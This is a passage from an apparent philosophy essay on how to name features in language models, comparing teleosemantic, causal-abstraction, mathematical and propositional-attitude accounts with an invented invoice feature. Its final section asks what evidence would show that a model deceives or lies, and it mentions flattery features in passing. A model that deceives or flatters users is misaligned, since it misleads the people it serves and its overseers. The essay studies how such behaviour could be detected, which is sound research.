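On a consumer-based theory of content, which does not require consciousness, the internal count that guides Claude's line breaks has content even if nobody asks Claude about it. A line break comes at the right place only if the line has about as many characters as the count indicates. If the count were 60 when the line had 46 characters, the count would be wrong and the break would come too early. Gurnee and colleagues compare the case to blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual part of the brain can guess where an object is without reporting that they see it.

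Gurnee and colleagues describe the model, when asked for the count, as encoding the same information again in a verbal format in the J-space. The original state doesn't seem to move there. The model then has two representations of the count, and a researcher who intervened on the reportable one could easily miss the other.

The researchers did not locate whatever keeps the continuation in Spanish, so the evidence about it is less direct. It could be a single state that represents the passage's language, or many states that each make particular words and endings more likely. The model still detected the French sentence after the swap, so something besides the swapped directions must distinguish the two languages. Training shaped the layers that use this information to predict the next word, and their predictions succeed if the passage is in Spanish. The information therefore has content for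 the model as much as the "Spanish" direction does.

The name "Spanish" may still imply too much about the representation the model uses to continue the passage. To continue it, the model has to produce words and endings that belong in this kind of text, but it doesn't have to connect them with García Márquez or the peseta. The name fits the direction in the J-space better, because the model uses that direction to make those connections.

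## Which notion of meaning should guide the naming of features

Papineau's rule makes "mine" a good name in Othello-GPT and "Spanish" a good name in Claude, because the later layers' responses succeed only if those names are true of the input. That rule is one of several possible rules for labelling features. Four current proposals differ on what makes a label right, and an invented example helps to compare them.

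Suppose a language model has a feature that is active at the end of lines such as "Total due:", and the passages that activate it most are all hospital invoices. The model writes a currency amount after these lines 95% of the time, but only 30% of the time when researchers set the feature to zero. When they copy the feature's value from an American invoice into a British hospital's appointment letter, after the word "Details:", the model writes an amount in pounds. An explainer model given only those passages would probably label the feature "hospital invoices".

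### Role and use

The philosopher Nicholas Shea proposed in 2018 that a state's content depends on how it helps a system succeed. Landau and Keren (2026) explain in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that this is a relaxed form of teleosemantics. On this view, learning, design and the stabilising of successful behaviour can give a state its function, as evolution can. Like Lalor, Shea holds that Swampman's states could acquire content after Swampman appeared. For Shea, this could happen as Swampman learned from feedback.

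Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, sets out a similar idea as four conditions. A system's internal state R represents z if:

- Information: R carries information about z, so that knowing R reduces the uncertainty about z. In symbols, H(z) − H(z | R) > 0.
- Exploitability: the system can use that information.
- Behaviour: using it enables robust behaviour related to z, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in the circumstances.
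- Role: R is one of the causes in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

A map of Toronto meets all four conditions for a traveller who navigates by it. If someone could only use the map to mop up milk, the second condition would not be met. The map also carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but it doesn't represent the ink because the traveller does nothing that relates to ink. Yetman holds that the four conditions together are sufficient but leaves open whether each is necessary.

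This approach is attractive mainly because it explains why behaviour holds up in unfamiliar cases. Yetman cites an experiment by Patel and Pavlick (2022), who gave a language model 60 examples of colour codes with their names and then asked it to name codes from another part of the spectrum. The right name was among its three most likely answers 34% of the time. When the researchers rotated the whole colour space, so that every code had a new name but the relations among the colours stayed the same, the figure was 36%. When they shuffled the names at random, it was 13%. A representation of how colours relate to one another explains these results more easily than memorised pairs of codes and names. The experiment bears only on the behaviour condition, because nobody identified the internal state responsible.

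Landau and Keren give another reason to look at how a system uses its states. Some researchers have found that large models trained on different data arrange their inputs in similar ways, and have suggested that the models are converging on the structure of reality. Landau and Keren reply that we can't tell what any state represents from similarity between models. They cite a 2026 study by Gröger and colleagues, who found that larger models are more likely to look similar by chance, and that much of the reported convergence disappeared after correcting for this. Landau and Keren recommend studying which later parts of a model use a state, and for what task.

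Several contents can still satisfy the four conditions. The invoice feature carries information about hospitals, bills and sums of money, and writing an amount relates to all three. Shea and Jacqueline Harding would narrow the choice by asking what would make the behaviour succeed or fail. Yetman rejects that requirement because a traveller who always holds the map upside down reliably gets lost but still has a map. This is a fair point about whether something is a representation at all, but without some standard of success it is hard to say which of several correlated things a state represents.

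A defender can use training to set the standard. The invoice feature's consumers are the later layers that favour currency amounts, and training reinforced that response when an amount came next. On the evidence so far, this standard gives the feature the label "a sum of money comes next".

### The algorithm a network implements

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) starts with a whole algorithm instead of a single state. Researchers write down a simple algorithm for a task and look for parts of the network that behave like its variables. Each part then gets its content from the variable it matches.

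Their example is a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The child sees two shapes and two faces, and has to say whether the relation within the first pair (same or different) is also the relation within the second. One algorithm for this has two intermediate variables:

- B₁ is 1 if the shapes are the same, and 0 if they differ.
- B₂ is 1 if the faces have the same expression, and 0 if they differ.
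- The answer is yes if B₁ = B₂.

For two diamonds and two smiling faces, both variables are 1 and the answer is yes. Researchers can then set the part of the network that supposedly holds B₂ to the value it had for one smiling and one frowning face. The answer should change to no, even though the faces in the current input still match. If all such swaps have the effects that the algorithm predicts, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, and this part represents whether the faces match. This conclusion assumes that the inputs stand for faces, so the method explains what the middle of a network represents only given assumptions about what its inputs and outputs represent.

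In a small network that the researchers built by hand, two units together do the job of B₂. If x₃ and x₄ are the two expressions, with 1 for a smile and 0 for a frown, the units compute

max(0, x₃ − x₄) and max(0, x₄ − x₃)

Both are 0 if the expressions match, and one is 1 if they don't. In a trained network, the researchers could not match the variables to groups of units. They found the variables only after rotating the activation space, which means the variables corresponded to directions.

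An algorithm is a demanding test of a label because it predicts what will happen when someone changes one variable and leaves the others alone. But the result depends on how freely researchers may match parts of the network to variables. Imagine a second circuit that computes B₁ and also computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. No part of it computes B₂. We can nevertheless define "B₂" as 1 when B₁ and the final answer are equal and 0 when they aren't, which gives the right value for every input:

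| B₁ | Final answer | "B₂" by this definition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

If researchers may replace parts of the calculation as well as change values, the second circuit passes every test for the first algorithm. Sutter and colleagues proved a much more general result in 2025. If a network performs a task, is large enough, and loses almost no information from layer to layer, then for any algorithm for that task, some mapping makes the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network. With loose enough mappings, the method would therefore support almost any label.

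Geiger and colleagues accept this result when the aim is only to explain and control one precisely defined behaviour, because researchers can use even an odd mapping to work out how to change the output. They want more from an explanation that has to predict new behaviour. A child who really uses the two-variable algorithm should still succeed if arrows pointing up or down replace the faces, because only the inputs to B₂ have changed. A mapping contrived to fit the original cases gives no reason to expect this. Geiger and colleagues report that Huang and colleagues (2025), who allowed only linear mappings, could use the variables they found to predict how language models would handle variants of a task, such as prices in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

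This reply is persuasive, but it makes the choice of mapping depend on an empirical assumption that could be wrong. Csordás and colleagues have found small networks that store sequences in a clearly nonlinear way, so a rule that allows only linear mappings would miss some real variables.

For the invoice feature, researchers might propose an algorithm in which B₁ is whether the text asks for payment and B₂ is the local currency. If B₁ is 1, the model writes an amount in currency B₂. When the researchers copied the feature from an American invoice into a British letter, the amount came out in pounds, so the feature matches B₁ and not B₂. Its label would be "this text asks for payment".

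### A gloss on the mathematics

Egan holds that the algorithm explains the behaviour without any everyday content. The adder in her example miscalculates if it goes from the states for 57 and 43 to the state for 99. If damage puts it into a state that researchers haven't assigned a number, she says it has malfunctioned but not miscalculated.

The 99 is an error only if researchers interpret the device as an adder. An engineer could instead describe it as computing a function that equals x + y for every pair except 57 and 43, where it equals 99, and then the output is correct. Addition is the better description if the device usually gives 100 for that pair and gave 99 only once. If it gives 99 every time, and its wiring treats that pair separately, the function with the exception may describe it better.

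Egan does assign mathematical content to the device's states. The input states represent the numbers to be added, the output state represents the sum, and the device that ends in the state for 99 misrepresents the sum. Everyday content is only a gloss that theorists add to explain how the mathematics helps in a particular environment. For example, a well-known theory of vision holds that an early stage computes a smoothing function of the brightness across the retina. In our world, sharp changes in the result tend to occur at the edges of objects, so theorists say the mechanism detects edges. In another world, the same calculation might not help an animal see at all.

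The case for Egan's view is strongest where the mathematics is nearly complete, as it is for modular addition. Neander (2015), in *Why I'm not a Content Pragmatist*, doubts that the view is stable. If a gloss is right because it serves a researcher's aims, then those aims must have content, and Egan's view doesn't explain where that content comes from. Neander also asks why a gloss would stay useful if nothing real corresponded to it.

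One can answer the first objection by applying the view only to states inside a brain or network and explaining people's aims in some other way. Neander allows this but says it leaves the original problem of intentionality unsolved. That matters less for naming features, since the people who name them already have aims, whatever explains those aims. The second objection is harder to avoid. If "asks for payment" keeps giving correct predictions and "birthday cards" never does, some fact about the network must explain the difference. Egan can agree that such a fact exists and call it mathematical. Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, argues that computation and content may be more closely linked than she allows. If so, she can't settle the mathematics first and add the content afterwards.

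For the invoice feature, the exact part of the description would be a formula such as

f = max(0, w · x + b)

where x is the list of activations, together with the amount f × vₖ that the feature directly adds to the score of each possible next token k. The label would depend on who wanted it. An archivist might write "hospital invoices", and an engineer who wanted to control the output might write "write an amount".

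### What the model believes or wants

So far the labels have named things or conditions. Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that such labels are not enough to understand what a system will do. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even a complete proposition doesn't show whether the system believes it or has it as a goal. For example, a system can believe that members of some group are often refused loans, or have their refusal as a goal. Philosophers call beliefs, goals and suppositions propositional attitudes.

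Chalmers proposes thought logging as a long-term aim. A thought log for a chess program might record that the program has the goal of winning, that it assigns a probability of 0.8 to a certain queen move winning, and that it therefore has the goal of making that move. To fill in such a log, researchers would need a theory of what gives a state its content. Chalmers expects this theory to combine information with use.

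Existing methods fall well short of this. Sparse autoencoders mostly find features for single concepts, and no dictionary could contain a feature for every proposition. Some features may not stand for concepts. For example, a feature that is active when a model flatters its user may be part of a tendency to flatter, in a model that doesn't represent flattery. Feng and colleagues (2024) made some progress with probes that detect which concepts belong together, which let them read off "Greg lives in Italy" rather than just "Greg" and "Italy", but their method works only for kinds of fact they chose in advance.

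An experiment by Meng and colleagues (2022) shows how hard it is to identify a belief. They changed a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. This advice suggests a changed belief, but when a prompt began "Rome has a tower called", the model did not complete it with "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed the tower was in Rome could use that belief in both directions.

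Chalmers argues that researchers can study "generalised" attitudes in language models, which are versions of belief and desire that don't require a mind. In this sense a thermostat represents that the room is at 60 degrees and has the goal of 70. Researchers can therefore do this work without settling whether a language model has a mind, which many people would deny. But a reader who learns that a model "believes" something will probably take this to mean more than it does for a thermostat.

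A researcher who followed Chalmers might label the invoice feature "the model judges that someone owes money". The evidence would fit "the model has the goal of stating an amount" about as well. To decide between the two labels, she would have to test whether the feature affects other things that depend on the debt, such as answers to questions about it.

### Four new cases for the invoice feature

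Suppose the researchers now test the feature on inputs for which these labels predict different results. The first row of the table gives the invented results, and the other rows show whether someone relying on each label would have predicted them. In the last test, the researchers increase the feature's activation while the model reads the total on a paid invoice, then ask the model whether the patient still owes anything.

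| | Garage invoice, at the total | Restaurant menu, after a dish | Hospital invoice stamped "paid in full", at the total | Question about the debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Active | Inactive, though the model writes a price | Active | Model correctly answers no |
| "Hospital invoices" | Wrong | Right | Right | No prediction |
| "A sum of money comes next" | Right | Wrong | Right | No prediction |
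| "This text asks for payment" | Right | Right | Wrong | No prediction |
| "The model judges that someone owes money" | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

The engineer's description, "write an amount", predicts only what will happen when someone raises the feature. The formula gives the feature's direct effect on every score once someone has measured the activations, but nobody could tell from the formula alone that the feature is active on garage invoices.

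A label can be correct even when it makes a wrong prediction, because the feature may have made an error. If the feature means "this text asks for payment", its activity on the paid invoice could be a false alarm. But the later layers correctly predicted an amount, since a paid invoice still has a total, so there is no error for a false alarm to explain. On the menu, the model wrote the price without the feature, so there is little reason to call its inactivity a miss. A better label would be "the total of a bill comes next".

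Defenders of role and use could adopt this label, because it fits what activates the feature and states a condition under which the feature's influence leads to correct predictions. Defenders of causal abstraction could redefine B₁ in the same way and run the swaps again. Here the two proposals differ mainly in whether they require an account of the other variables. Egan could also adopt the label, as a gloss that suits more purposes than the others. Chalmers's question remains open, because the last test is evidence against one belief but doesn't show what the model does believe about the debt.

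### Should the purpose decide?

The label "hospital invoices" did badly in these tests, but it might still be the best one for searching a hospital's archive, where nearly every bill is a hospital invoice. It would be useless in a garage's archive. The label "write an amount" may be enough for steering if someone has also measured how strongly to raise the feature. A researcher who wants to predict what the model will do with a new kind of document would do better with the algorithm, because it specifies how the feature combines with the currency.

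These differences support choosing the notion of meaning to suit the purpose. Williams and colleagues argue against looking for one true way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without treating any one level as the real one, and researchers who want to control outputs may need different parts from those who want to detect deception. When a larger autoencoder splits one feature into several, the finer division may suit a different question. Researchers also differ in their aims. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes six research orientations, from one that seeks a complete account of a model's mechanisms to one that judges methods by how well they perform on practical safety tasks. Requiring a full causal account before anyone could label a feature would take a lot of work and be of little use to an archivist.

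One argument for a single standard is that people use labels that others wrote for different purposes. Someone may label a feature "hospital invoices" to make an archive searchable, and another researcher may later find the label in a database and conclude that the model treats hospitals differently from garages. With a single standard, the second researcher would know what the label meant.

Neander argues that an ecologist can call a toad's food "prey" without supposing that the toad represents it as prey, because only the ecologist needs that concept. Likewise, the archivist's interest in hospitals is no reason to think the model's feature is about hospitals. Neander adds that people interested in different abilities often give descriptions that don't compete. A state that carries information about a target and also initiates a movement towards it can have both contents at once. "The total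 of a bill comes next" and "write an amount" could both be true of the invoice feature, and choosing one to suit a purpose wouldn't make either a mere gloss.

The two sides are partly arguing about different decisions. A label's purpose can reasonably determine which true things it mentions, how precise it is and how much it should be tested, but not whether the feature is active on garage invoices or whether later layers use it. Researchers can therefore keep a single standard of evidence for what the model represents and still give the same feature many labels, as long as they don't present a label written for searching as a claim about what the model represents. This doesn't refute Egan, who could accept the same rule as a good convention for researchers.

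Claims about deception need the strictest evidence because they attribute several attitudes at once. Williams and colleagues explain that, on the usual definition, deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to have a false belief. Lying requires asserting something that one doesn't believe. A model can write a false sentence by mistake, as a joke or in a story without deceiving or lying. A feature labelled "deception" might be active in all these cases, and on news reports about fraud.

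Suppose the model adds up an invoice and writes $900 when the correct total is $90. To call this deception, researchers would need evidence that the model represented the total as $90, that it had the goal of making the reader believe the total was $900, and that this goal helped produce the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein (2025) propose four requirements for the first of these, a belief in a language model: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They hold that a state can meet these requirements to varying degrees. Finding "$90" in the activations with a probe would not be enough, and even good evidence that the model used that figure would not show why it wrote $900. The model could have had a goal of misleading the reader, or it could have made an error in copying the number.
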